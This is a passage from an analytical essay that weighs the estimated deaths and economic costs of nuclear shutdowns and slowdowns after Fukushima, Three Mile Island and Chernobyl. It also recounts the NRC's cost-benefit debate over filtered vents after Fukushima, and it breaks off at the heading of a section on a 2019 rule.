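The price increases are useful evidence because households did not cause them. Their size depended on how much nuclear power a region had lost and what replaced it, and their timing depended on when the ministry approved them. If people in one region use less power and die more often in the cold after an increase, while people in a region without one do not, the price is a plausible cause. Neidell and colleagues also accounted for each city's seasonal pattern and its death rate in each year, which removes slow changes such as ageing and most of the effect of local energy-saving campaigns.

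They estimated three links in the chain:

1. A 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of two months because people see the new price only when the bill arrives. The response was clearest in winter.
2. Each extra hour below 0°C raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. A full day of such cold raised it by about 0.67%.
3. A 10% higher price added about 0.01% to the effect of each freezing hour, roughly a third of the effect in step 2.

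Hot weather had no measurable effect, probably because over 90% of homes in these cities have air conditioning.

In the 21 cities, hours below freezing accounted for 1,683 deaths a year from 2011 to 2014. The price rises accounted for 320 of these deaths a year, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so dividing 1,280 by 0.28 gives the national figure of over 4,500. This assumes that the rest of the country has the same weather, the same response to prices and the same vulnerability to cold.

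### How firm the estimate is

The estimate of 1,280 deaths has a wide statistical margin. The uncertainty in step 3 alone allows anything from about 400 to 2,200.

Oil rose above $100 a barrel in 2012, partly because of unrest in the Middle East, so electricity bills would have risen somewhat even with the reactors running. The steps can still show how a given price rise affects deaths, but not that the shutdown caused the whole rise. Okinawa, which had no reactors, saw an increase of 14%. If fuel markets alone would have raised prices by that much everywhere, the shutdown caused only about 50% to 65% of the increases in Tokyo, Kansai and Hokkaido, and the deaths attributed to it should fall in proportion. But Japan's extra gas purchases may have helped push up fuel prices, including Okinawa's, in which case the shutdown's share would be larger.

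Neidell and colleagues' total is also lower because they multiplied each year's deaths by that year's price change, 5.8% on average, instead of the accumulated rise since the accident. Prices that rise 5.8% a year for four years end up 25% higher and average about 15% higher over the period, so using the accumulated rise would make the total roughly two and a half times as large.

The claim of "at least 1,280" deaths is too confident because the data cannot measure the effect of higher electricity prices in the most common kind of cold weather. The cities have five times as many hours between 0 and 4°C as below zero, and those hours also raise the death rate, so higher prices should have made them deadlier too. But the estimated price effect in that band is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the total leaves it out. Including it at face value would cancel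 all 1,280 deaths.

Sapporo, in Hokkaido, has about 1.9 million of the sample's 35 million people but roughly 60% of the sample's exposure to freezing hours. Homes there more often burn kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less. The price effect per freezing hour is larger when Hokkaido is excluded, which supports the idea that higher electricity prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less. But if higher prices killed nobody in Sapporo, a rough calculation with that larger effect gives about 650 deaths in the other twenty cities.

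All of this also applies to the national figure. The other 72% of the population includes snowy northern prefectures, which would raise the total, and more homes with kerosene heaters, which would lower it.

The shutdown also led the government to set targets for cutting electricity use, to avoid blackouts. The targets varied between regions and over time, and the government urged people to use less air conditioning. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that deaths rose with the targets, especially on very hot days. Neidell and colleagues think the two results differ because much of the drop in summer electricity use came from campaigns rather than prices. The summer deaths should therefore be added to the winter ones. The shutdown did not cause all of the summer deaths, though, because the earthquake had also damaged coal, oil and gas plants, which made the shortages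 of 2011 worse.

Neither total includes deaths from air pollution, the main harm in the German estimates. Most of the replacement power in the Tokyo and Kansai regions came from gas, which is much cleaner than coal, but Hokkaido relied on coal and oil.

### The evacuation

The accident itself prompted the evacuation, which would have happened whatever Japan did with its other reactors. The Japanese parliament's inquiry found that at least 60 hospital and nursing-home patients from the area had died by the end of March 2011, the month of the accident, many after long journeys without proper care. A study of nursing homes by Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that residents' death rate after evacuation was 2.7 times the rate before.

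Japan keeps an official count of "disaster-related deaths", which are deaths after the disaster from exhaustion, interrupted treatment, suicide or similar causes. Local panels decide each case, and the family receives a payment if the death is recognized. Fukushima prefecture has counted more than 2,300 such deaths, mostly of people over 65. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed roughly 1,600 people there. The count includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami, so it overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun asked municipalities which deaths they linked to the nuclear accident and counted 1,232 by March 2015 and 1,368 a year later.

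Could fewer people have moved? Philip Thomas, Ian Waddington and colleagues addressed this with the J-value, or judgement value, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi* (2017). The method assumes that people value both income and years of life, and it asks how much income they would give up for a longer life. For a group of *N* people with average income *G* who would each gain *δX* years, the most worth spending is

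*V = N × G × δX / (1 − ε)*

where *ε* measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people grow richer. The J-value is the actual cost divided by *V*, and a measure with a J-value above 1 costs more than it is worth. For example, with *ε* at 0.9, a measure that saves each person three months of life is worth up to two and a half years' income per person.

Thomas and colleagues found that the radiation dose avoided did not justify the long-term relocation of any of the 160,000 people moved at Fukushima. Staying in even the worst-affected town would have shortened the average resident's life by less than three months. At Chernobyl, they found that relocation was justified for between 26% and 62% of the 115,000 people moved in 1986, and for none of the 220,000 moved after 1990.

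These results concern permanent or long-term moves and are only weak evidence against the first evacuation. In March 2011, officials did not know how much more radiation would escape, and the wind carried most of what did escape out to sea. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated in 2013 that evacuation had spared some adults a dose of up to about 50 millisieverts and some infants a thyroid dose of up to 750 milligrays, enough to noticeably raise their risk of cancer. Averages over a town's whole population also obscure the risk to children.

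The J-value also leaves out fear, damaged farms and the wish to keep a community together. Counting these would favour moving for some families and staying for others. It also omits deaths caused by relocation, and counting those would strengthen the case for moving fewer people. Evacuating hospitals more slowly, and sheltering patients indoors until ambulances and beds were ready, would probably have saved lives.

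Japan has been slow to act on that lesson. When Niigata prefecture accepted the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, it asked the national government about progress on seven matters, including indoor shelters and evacuation roads. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that by November 2026, ten months after unit 6 restarted, work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and none of the 88 road sites was complete.

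### Did the shutdown kill more people than the accident?

The claim that Japan's decision to stop nuclear production "caused more harm than good" comes from *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), the first version of the study of electricity prices. Neidell and colleagues repeated the phrase in a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and World Nuclear News put it in a headline. The peer-reviewed 2021 version has a new title and drops that verdict from its introduction, though Neidell and colleagues still hold that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. The estimates of 1,280 and 4,500 deaths did not change.

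Conca (2019) went further, writing in *Shutting Down All Of Japan's Nuclear Plants After Fukushima* that the closures had killed more people than the earthquake and tsunami, about 20,000. Even the national estimate, extended at the same rate to late 2019, gives fewer than 10,000 deaths.

| Cause | Estimated deaths | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 130 (range 15 to 1,100) | Projected future cancers |
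| Evacuation | 1,232 | Newspaper count to March 2015 |
| Higher electricity prices | 1,280 | 21 cities, 2011 to 2014 |
| Higher electricity prices | over 4,500 | Extrapolated to all Japan, 2011 to 2014 |

The government has also accepted that radiation caused one plant worker's death from lung cancer. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident is true if the national extrapolation is right, but false if only the 21 cities are counted. If fuel markets caused half of the price rise, the shutdown's national toll falls to about 2,300, which is still above the newspaper count of deaths from the accident but close to the official count. The comparison also attributes evacuation deaths to the accident, although some resulted from how officials carried out the evacuation.

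Even a correct ranking would not settle whether the shutdown was an overcorrection, because closing other reactors could only prevent deaths from future accidents. By extrapolation, the shutdown led to about 1,100 winter deaths a year. If another accident would kill 2,500 people, including deaths from the evacuation, the shutdown would have to prevent one roughly every two years to save lives overall.

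### When a pause becomes too long

An accident causes losses other than deaths. The Institute of Energy Economics, Japan, estimated in 2016 that idling a one-gigawatt reactor for a year adds 60 billion yen in fuel costs and 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The total comes to nearly 100 billion yen if the carbon dioxide is valued at $50 a tonne and the reactor's share of the extrapolated winter deaths at $7.9 million each, the value of a statistical life used for Germany. If an accident cost 80 trillion yen, the highest estimate for Fukushima, idling the reactor would break even at an accident probability of about 1 in 800 per year.

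Japan had one such accident in roughly 1,500 reactor-years before 2011, a rate only about a factor of two below that threshold. The world rate used for Germany is far lower, between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 95,000. One accident is weak evidence for a national rate, and choosing Japan because it had the accident biases the rate upwards. But Fukushima also showed that Japanese operators had not kept up with flood and earthquake hazards, so the world average understated the risk at plants that nobody had rechecked. Stopping them for inspection was defensible, and probably right for the most exposed ones.

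If new walls, backup power and vents cut a plant's accident risk to a tenth of Japan's historical rate, each further year it sits idle costs nearly twenty times as much as the accident harm prevented. The upgrades cost between $700 million and $1 billion per reactor, and fuel savings repay that in under two years of operation.

Much, but not all, of the waiting therefore looks like overcorrection. The long reviews kept Tsuruga 2 from running above a possible fault, and Hamaoka's false earthquake data came to light before its reactors restarted. It is harder to justify keeping reactors that eventually passed idle for so long, especially where the remaining work addressed a smaller danger than flooding. The NRA moved towards that view in August 2026, when it said it would count the five-year deadline for anti-terrorism facilities from the start of operation instead of from approval of the construction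 plan. The change lets Onagawa 2 keep running while its operator finishes the work. The reactor would otherwise have had to stop in December 2026, according to RYT9.

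## Reactors never built after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The German and Japanese estimates start from reactors that existed and then stopped operating. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, most of the possible loss comes from reactors that were never built, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been as well as what effect each would have had.

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes caused one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, to lose cooling water and partly melt. Little radioactivity escaped. People nearby received an average dose of 17 microsieverts, less than two days of natural background radiation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found no injuries. President Carter had been calling for faster reactor licensing that March, but by April he was describing nuclear power as a last resort (Poberejsky and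 Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). The NRC tightened its rules and inspections, and it approved no new reactors until 2012.

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986, negligent operation and a flawed design led to explosions that destroyed a reactor and its building, and the fire that followed spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) estimates tens of thousands of resulting cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, most of them undetectable among the cancers that would have occurred anyway. Only the Soviet Union and its allies used that type of reactor, so the accident revealed less about the risk in other countries than Three Mile Island did.

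About 20 new reactors a year came online worldwide in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after the accident the rate was four a year.

### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

The best evidence on what happens when reactors stop comes from a smaller event, the 1985 shutdown of five reactors at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA, a government-owned power company in the south-eastern United States, ran dams, coal plants and two nuclear plants, and met almost all of its region's demand itself. After Three Mile Island the NRC inspected reactors more strictly. Inspectors recorded 652 violations at TVA's Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984, and TVA stopped all three reactors there in March 1985. That August it also stopped the two at Sequoyah, after a contractor reported that staff could not safely shut them down in an accident. Sequoyah stayed off for three years and Browns Ferry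 for about five.

*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014), a working paper whose final version came out in 2017, compared the 18 months before the shutdowns with the 18 months after. The two plants had been generating about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month. TVA's coal plants increased their output by about the same amount, with the largest increase, 431 gigawatt-hours a month, at the Paradise plant. Severnini adjusted for rainfall and temperature because a drought cut TVA's hydroelectric output in 1985.

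Severnini then compared babies born near the coal plants that ran harder with babies born near those that did not. Near Paradise, birth weight fell by 134 grams from an average of 3,267, or 4.1%. The figure usually quoted, 5.4%, comes from a separate calculation using the logarithm of weight. Babies born in the first three months after the shutdown showed no clear loss. Those born in the next three months were 97 grams lighter, and those born in the three months after that were 146 grams lighter, as one would expect if longer exposure in the womb does more harm. He also tested a false shutdown date in 1979 and found no effect.

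The size of the effect is much harder to accept. Birth weight fell only around Paradise, although dust in the air rose by about as much around the Cumberland plant. Severnini suggests that dust becomes harmful above about 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a level that the air around Cumberland did not reach. But with only one county above that level and one below it, some other change near Paradise could explain the difference just as well.

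Severnini's result implies a loss of 11 grams of birth weight for each extra microgram of dust, which he says is at least twice what earlier studies found. The gap is much wider, because the working paper contains an error in converting between two measures of dust. Earlier studies found a loss of 8.4 grams for every 10 micrograms of particles smaller than 10 micrometres. Such particles make up about 48% of all dust, so 10 micrograms of total dust should reduce birth weight by about 4 grams. Severnini divided by 0.48 instead of multiplying and got 17.5. With the correct conversion, his effect is about 27 times what the earlier studies predict. Other pollutants from the plant may account for some of the difference. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, he called the drop "really, really surprising".

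The finding that coal almost completely replaced nuclear power is therefore much better supported than the finding about babies. Neither finding shows that the shutdowns were an overcorrection, because inspectors had found real defects and Severnini did not estimate how much the repairs reduced the risk of an accident.

### Gas in California

The substitute was different when the San Onofre plant closed in 2012. The closure began with a leak in one of the plant's steam generators, although Severnini groups it with Germany's as a reaction to Fukushima. Tubes in both reactors' generators had worn out early. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the owner gave up on restarting the plant in June 2013 while waiting for the NRC to decide whether one reactor could run at reduced power.

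The plant had supplied about 8% of California's electricity. In *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, Davis and Hausman (2015) predicted how each remaining plant would respond to the closure from how it had behaved before, much as Jarvis and colleagues modelled plants in Germany. Gas plants inside the state replaced most of the lost output. In the first twelve months, the closure raised the cost of generating power by $350 million and carbon dioxide emissions by 9 million tons, which Davis and Hausman valued at almost $320 million.

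Running San Onofre had also cost about $350 million a year, so closing it probably made sense for the owner. It made less sense for society, although $320 million a year would also have to cover the repairs, the waste and the remaining accident risk. The plant's location between Los Angeles and San Diego added to the cost of closing it. Power lines from northern California could not carry enough electricity to replace it when demand was high, so more expensive plants in the south had to run.

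The Tennessee and California studies each cover a few years in one region and examine plants whose output anyone can check. The long-run estimates cover reactors that were never built, so no output records exist for them.

### 389 reactors and 318 million years of life

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimated the worldwide effect of Chernobyl. Their July 2024 draft reaches its headline figure in three steps:

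1. For 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, they compared the yearly growth in the number of running reactors before and after 1986. Growth fell by an average of 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 reactors.
2. They used satellite readings from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the haze over the nearest city cleared after a nuclear plant opened. Outside China it fell by about a fifth.
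3. They converted the cleaner air into longer lives, with published estimates, and got 816,058 years of life per plant. Multiplied by 389, this gives about 318 million years worldwide. By extending past trends they attributed 141 million of those years to the United States, which they think lost 173 reactors, and 33 million to Britain, which lost 40.

Makarin and colleagues warn that the result "should not be interpreted literally", mainly because the pollution data begin long after Chernobyl. They also did not put a value on the accidents that building fewer reactors would have prevented.

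The estimated number of reactors never built depends on what would have happened without the accidents. In 1985, 363 reactors were running after about 29 years of building, an average of 12.5 a year. Since then the net increase has been about 2.3 a year. The estimate of 389 missing reactors assumes that the earlier average would have continued until 2024. The next table shows how the estimate changes with other assumptions. Its last two rows come from other versions of the same comparison in the draft.

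| Growth without Chernobyl | Missing reactors | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the average before 1986 | 389 | 318 million |
| Would have halved anyway | 151 | 123 million |
| Would have fallen to a quarter anyway | 32 | 26 million |
| Rises with each country's income | 882 | 720 million |
| Follows each country's own trend | 787 | 642 million |

These rows differ by a factor of 28, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. Statistical error in the 0.301 estimate adds further uncertainty, with a range of about 70 to 710 missing reactors.

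Construction times are strong evidence against the first row. A reactor takes nearly seven and a half years on average from the start of construction to commercial operation, so most of the reactors that failed to open in the late 1980s would have had to start construction before Chernobyl. An accident can delay half-built plants. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), the 2023 version of the work, attributes the slowdown in democracies to such delays, but they cannot explain reactors that nobody had begun to build.

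The estimate of years of life saved per plant is doubtful too. Makarin and colleagues measured the effect of opening a whole plant, then multiplied it by a number of single reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants, and at that ratio the total should be over 40% lower. The working paper by Jarvis and colleagues, whose death count is probably too high, attributes 1,100 deaths a year to Germany's loss of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power. That implies a one-gigawatt reactor prevents about 165 deaths a year, which saves some 1,300 years of life at eight years per death. It would have to run for about 600 years to save the estimated 816,058 years of life.

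### Older reactors and fossil-fuel money

Two other findings in the draft do not depend on the extrapolation. After Chernobyl, the slowdown raised the average age of democracies' reactors by nearly four years relative to other countries. Makarin and colleagues also used past incidents to estimate how risk changes with a reactor's age and design, and found that the predicted risk of an incident in democracies rose by about a quarter of the overall average. Most such incidents are much smaller than a meltdown, but a policy that blocks new reactors while old ones keep running can raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

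They also looked at who gained. In the United States, they matched donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills. Before Chernobyl, politicians who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they were less likely to do so, mainly in close votes. The companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often from 1987, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

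This is good evidence that nuclear power's competitors took advantage of the accident, but it does not show how many reactors they stopped. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and US utilities had placed their last reactor order in 1978.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) brought the draft to a wider audience. In it, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The number of running reactors kept rising until about then only because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered long before.

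### An America without Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex attribute roughly the same shortfall in American reactors to Three Mile Island. They built a synthetic United States to match the country's nuclear growth before 1979, much as Loiacono and colleagues built a synthetic Germany. By 2020 the synthetic country had 284 reactors, while the real one had 96. The gap of 188 is close to the 173 that Makarin and colleagues attribute to Chernobyl, but the two accidents cannot each have caused the whole loss.

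The comparison favours a large estimate of the number of reactors never built. Poberejsky and Gex exclude countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden because these also restricted nuclear power and so, they argue, would contaminate the control group. That is reasonable if Three Mile Island caused the restrictions. But if those countries also had weak demand or rising costs, excluding them removes the cases that show what might have happened in America without the accident. The match before the accident is also poor. Between 1970 and 1980 the real fleet grew by 41 reactors and the synthetic one by 67, so the two were already diverging. The synthetic country then added 70 more reactors between 2000 and 2010, when American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year.

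Poberejsky and Gex's most striking result, that nuclear power could have supplied 94% of the present grid, needs a second assumption. They argue that the accident also stopped research, and that without it a new reactor in 2020 would have had a capacity of about 4 gigawatts instead of 1.25. This rests on a correlation between reactor size and the number of patents in one category, "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", which fell sharply after 1979. That category covers technologies such as nuclear batteries, which draw power from decaying material. Patents on reactors and nuclear power plants belong to two other categories, which had no such break and no clear relation to reactor size. Poberejsky and Gex call the causal effect of patents on capacity incredibly difficult to estimate.

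To count deaths, they assumed that new nuclear power would replace oil first, then coal, then gas. They used a rate of 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, derived from a US Environmental Protection Agency projection. They also cited a European estimate for coal that works out at 24.5 deaths per million tonnes. The table applies both rates to their scenarios and adds a scenario in which the accident caused half of the gap.

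| Scenario, 1979 to 2020 | Carbon dioxide avoided | Deaths at 40 per million tonnes | Deaths at 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 more reactors by 2020, growing to 4 gigawatts | 56.5 billion tonnes | 2.26 million | 1.39 million |
| 188 more reactors by 2020, ordinary size | 30.7 billion tonnes | 1.23 million | 0.75 million |
| Half as many, ordinary size | 15.4 billion tonnes | 0.61 million | 0.38 million |

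Excluding the giant reactors cuts the published toll by almost half, and two further moderate changes bring it to a sixth of the published figure. Even the second row looks high, since it implies about 30,000 deaths a year from an average of roughly 120 missing reactors. Scientific American cites a 2010 study by the US National Research Council, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s, which would narrow the gap between the two estimates.

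### The slowdown before the accidents

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. In a longer article, Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. They describe several causes that had nothing to do with the accident:

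- Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 growth slowed to about 3%, which doubles it every 23 or so.
- Utilities kept building for the old rate. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41%.
- Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes years to build before it earns anything.
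- Construction costs were already rising fast. They also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

Official forecasters made the same mistake as the utilities. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have been enough to generate all the electricity Americans actually used. Using that forecast as the counterfactual would show thousands of missing reactors even if no accident had happened.

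A similar explanation may hold for the rest of the world. A study co-authored by Aleh Cherp examined when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors, according to a summary by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University. From the 1960s to the 1980s, nuclear power spread to nearly all rich or large countries with fast-growing demand, except a few with very large fossil-fuel resources. By the 1990s, few such countries were left without reactors. The democracies in which Makarin and colleagues found the sharpest slowdown were mostly rich countries that already had reactors.

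Poberejsky and Gex have a fair reply to the 40% figure. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors under construction before Three Mile Island, and they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a partly built plant is a much more drastic step than cancelling an order. But interest rates of 20% and excess capacity also affected utilities in those years, so the timing alone cannot show how many of the reactors were abandoned because of the accident.

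Construction costs also depend partly on politics. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If Three Mile Island strengthened local opposition, the accident caused some of the cost increase after 1979. The 40% figure therefore sorts cancellations only by date, and it does not show that the accident caused the other 60%.

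### Counting only the reactors under construction

A more modest estimate is possible without any long-run trend. When the accident happened, 94 American reactors were in various stages of construction. Utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Suppose that they had completed all 42, and that each had generated 7 terawatt-hours a year in place of coal, as the Tennessee Valley evidence suggests for the 1980s. At the European rate of 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour,

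*42 × 7 × 24.5 ≈ 7,200 deaths a year*

or about 216,000 over thirty years. That is less than a tenth of the 2.26 million. It is also too high as an estimate of the accident's effect, because weak demand and high interest rates would have ended some of these projects anyway. In later years the extra reactors would have replaced more gas and less coal, as at San Onofre. If the accident caused half of the cancellations, the figure falls to about 108,000. It leaves out any reactors that utilities might have ordered later, but they had stopped ordering before the accident.

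Higher output from existing reactors may offset part of this loss. The average American reactor produced about 60% of its maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000. Better management by the safety body that the industry founded after Three Mile Island probably helped, as did the deregulation of electricity markets. Across a fleet of roughly 100 gigawatts, the improvement adds about 260 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the 294 that the 42 cancelled reactors would have generated. Nobody has established how much of the improvement came from the response to the accident, but if even a third did, it would cancel much of the harm in the lower estimate.

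Each cancelled reactor would also have cost billions of dollars to finish, and that saving should be counted against the benefits lost by cancelling it. For these reasons, the American response as a whole cannot confidently be called an overcorrection, although parts of it may have been.

A cost calculation can include the measured replacement of nuclear power by coal in Tennessee and by gas in California without adjustment. The estimate from the 42 cancelled reactors can serve as a rough upper limit for plants already under construction. The calculation should leave out the totals of 318 million years of life lost and 2.3 million deaths, because most of each total comes from assumptions about growth that had largely proved wrong before either accident.

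## How the US nuclear regulator responded to Fukushima

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let American reactors keep running after Fukushima while it changed their requirements. Twelve days after the tsunami, its chairman ordered a review, and a task force of six senior staff members made twelve recommendations in July 2011. The task force judged a similar chain of events unlikely in the United States and found that continued operation did not "pose an imminent risk to public health and safety", as the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts.

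On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. Two required every plant to be able to cool its fuel indefinitely without its permanent electricity supply and to measure the water level in its spent fuel pool reliably. The third required reliable vents for releasing pressure at 31 reactors with designs similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi. The NRC also told owners to inspect their existing flood and earthquake defences, which they did by November 2012, and to recalculate both hazards with current data.

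The industry met the first order with a plan called FLEX. Owners bought portable pumps, generators, batteries and hoses, stored them where an extreme event should not destroy them, and trained staff to connect them. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant has the same type of containment as Fukushima Daiichi. In the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013), the Authority's chief nuclear officer described a large diesel generator and a pump for each Browns Ferry reactor, in a new building designed to withstand floods, tornadoes and earthquakes. The main strength of FLEX is that it works whatever has cut the power. But the equipment has to survive the event, so owners still need to know how high a flood could rise.

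### The backfit rule

The NRC cannot order every improvement it would like. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, protects owners who built to one set of requirements from having to meet a costlier set for little gain. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC demands after licensing it. As the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* explains, officials have to settle up to four questions:

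1. Does the plant fail to meet a requirement that already binds it? If so, the NRC can order the change without a cost-benefit analysis.
2. Is the change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or does the commission want to raise the level of protection that counts as adequate? If so, the NRC can again order it, and may not consider the cost at all.
3. If neither exception applies, would the change substantially increase overall protection?
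4. If it would, does the increase justify the direct and indirect costs?

The NRC cannot consider costs in the second step because of a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what adequate protection required.

Adequate protection has no numerical definition, so the commission has wide discretion over which measures are exempt from the cost test. It exempted FLEX and the 2012 vents, which help stop fuel from melting. Its staff did not exempt equipment that only limits the release of radioactivity after a meltdown, so that equipment had to pass the third and fourth steps.

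### Filters for 31 reactors

The containment is the sealed structure around a reactor. The 31 reactors have small containments, in which steam and hydrogen from melting fuel quickly raise the pressure. An earlier study of one such plant had estimated a chance of about 75% that the containment would fail after a core melt. Opening a vent can save the structure but lets out radioactive gas. A pool of water inside the containment captures some of the gas first, and a filter on the vent would catch much more.

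In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended ordering owners to install filters. They assumed that each reactor had a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of an accident in which the vent would matter, and that it would run for another 25 years. To convert a yearly benefit into a present value, they discounted it at 3% a year, which amounts to multiplying it by

*(1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ 17.6*

A filtered vent would cut the public's expected radiation dose by 8.2 person-rem a year. (One person-rem is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person.) The NRC valued each person-rem at $2,000, so the health benefit was

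*8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 ≈ $290,000 per reactor*

Avoided damage to property outside the plant added $600,000, avoided damage on the site $430,000, and lower doses to workers $19,000. The total benefit was $1.3 million, against a cost of $16.1 million. The staff also analysed a cheaper option, an unfiltered vent that would keep working after the fuel had melted. Subtracting its costs and benefits from those of the filtered vent gives the costs and benefits of the filter alone.

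| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter | Filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Benefit at the staff's accident rate | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Benefit at ten times that rate | $7.8 million | $13.4 million | $5.6 million |
| The same, with each person-rem valued at $4,000 | $9.4 million | $16.5 million | $7.1 million |
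| Break-even accident rate per year, at $2,000 per person-rem | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 2,000 |

The filtered vent passed the cost-benefit test only when NRC staff raised both the assumed accident rate and the dollar value assigned to each person-rem of radiation exposure. Even then, most of the benefit came from the vent, and the filter alone cost twice as much as its benefit was worth. For all 31 reactors, the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* estimated the cost at $520 million to $670 million and the measured benefit at $42 million to $87 million.

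The staff conceded that the measured benefits of filters did not justify their cost. They argued that the estimates were highly uncertain and that filters had benefits nobody had priced, such as a smaller evacuation and an extra barrier where the containment was weak. Officials had used the same kind of argument to justify rear-view cameras in cars, but the measured benefits of cameras covered roughly half their cost, compared with about a tenth for filters. Foreign practice supported the staff's position, since 38 of the 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, the broader type to which the 31 belong, had filters or a commitment to install them.

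Uncertainty about the loss from an accident is a better argument for filters than uncertainty about the accident rate. The latter is a weak argument because the true rate could also be lower than the estimate. In one of the staff's main simulations, an accident caused $850 million of damage outside the plant, and in the most pessimistic one it caused $33 billion. The lowest estimate for Fukushima is about $330 billion, or $110 billion for each of the three melted reactors. With a loss of $110 billion per reactor and the staff's accident rate, a filter would pay for itself if it prevented a little over a third of the damage that would remain with a stronger vent.

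Plant owners doubted that a filter would prevent so much. At the commission's January 2013 briefing, Maria Korsnick of Constellation, which owned some of the affected reactors, explained that unless operators cool molten fuel with water, it will break through the containment and gas will escape through the breach, bypassing the filter. She wanted each plant to combine water, sprays and careful venting, and to add a filter only where analysis showed a need. Stenger (2013), a lawyer writing for three owners, objected in *Backfitting Analysis for Filtered Vents for Mark I and II BWRs* that the NRC had previously based decisions on unpriced benefits only in areas that are hard to measure, such as security and drug testing. He also cited estimates that a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million.

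The commission voted 3–2 in March 2013 to require the stronger vents without filters (Wald, 2013, *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*). In *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, Beyond Nuclear, a group opposed to nuclear power, counts the vote as 4–1 against ordering filters. The two counts are compatible because three commissioners wanted the question of filtering to go through a slower rulemaking, the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted filters at once, and Kristine Svinicki opposed ordering them. Macfarlane said that a visit to the deserted villages around Fukushima had influenced her.

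The stronger vents also failed the cost test at the staff's accident rate, but they provided over half the measured benefit of the filtered version for an eighth of the cost. Two years later the staff abandoned their own recommendation. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commission that more detailed work had lowered the estimated frequency of meltdowns after a long power failure. The work had also shown that pumping in water from outside, as owners already planned to do, would prevent many containment failures. That August the commission decided 3–1 not even to ask for public comment on filters, according to the office of Senator Edward Markey (2015), who was pressing for them.

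The new analysis supports the 2013 vote, but it left out sabotage and terrorism. It also judged whether safety gains were "substantial" mainly against the NRC's safety goals, which limit an individual's risk of dying from radiation. That risk was less than a tenth of the limit with or without filters. But the evacuation at Fukushima did more harm than the radiation, so a test based on radiation deaths leaves out most of the harm that filters would reduce.

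### The 2019 rule

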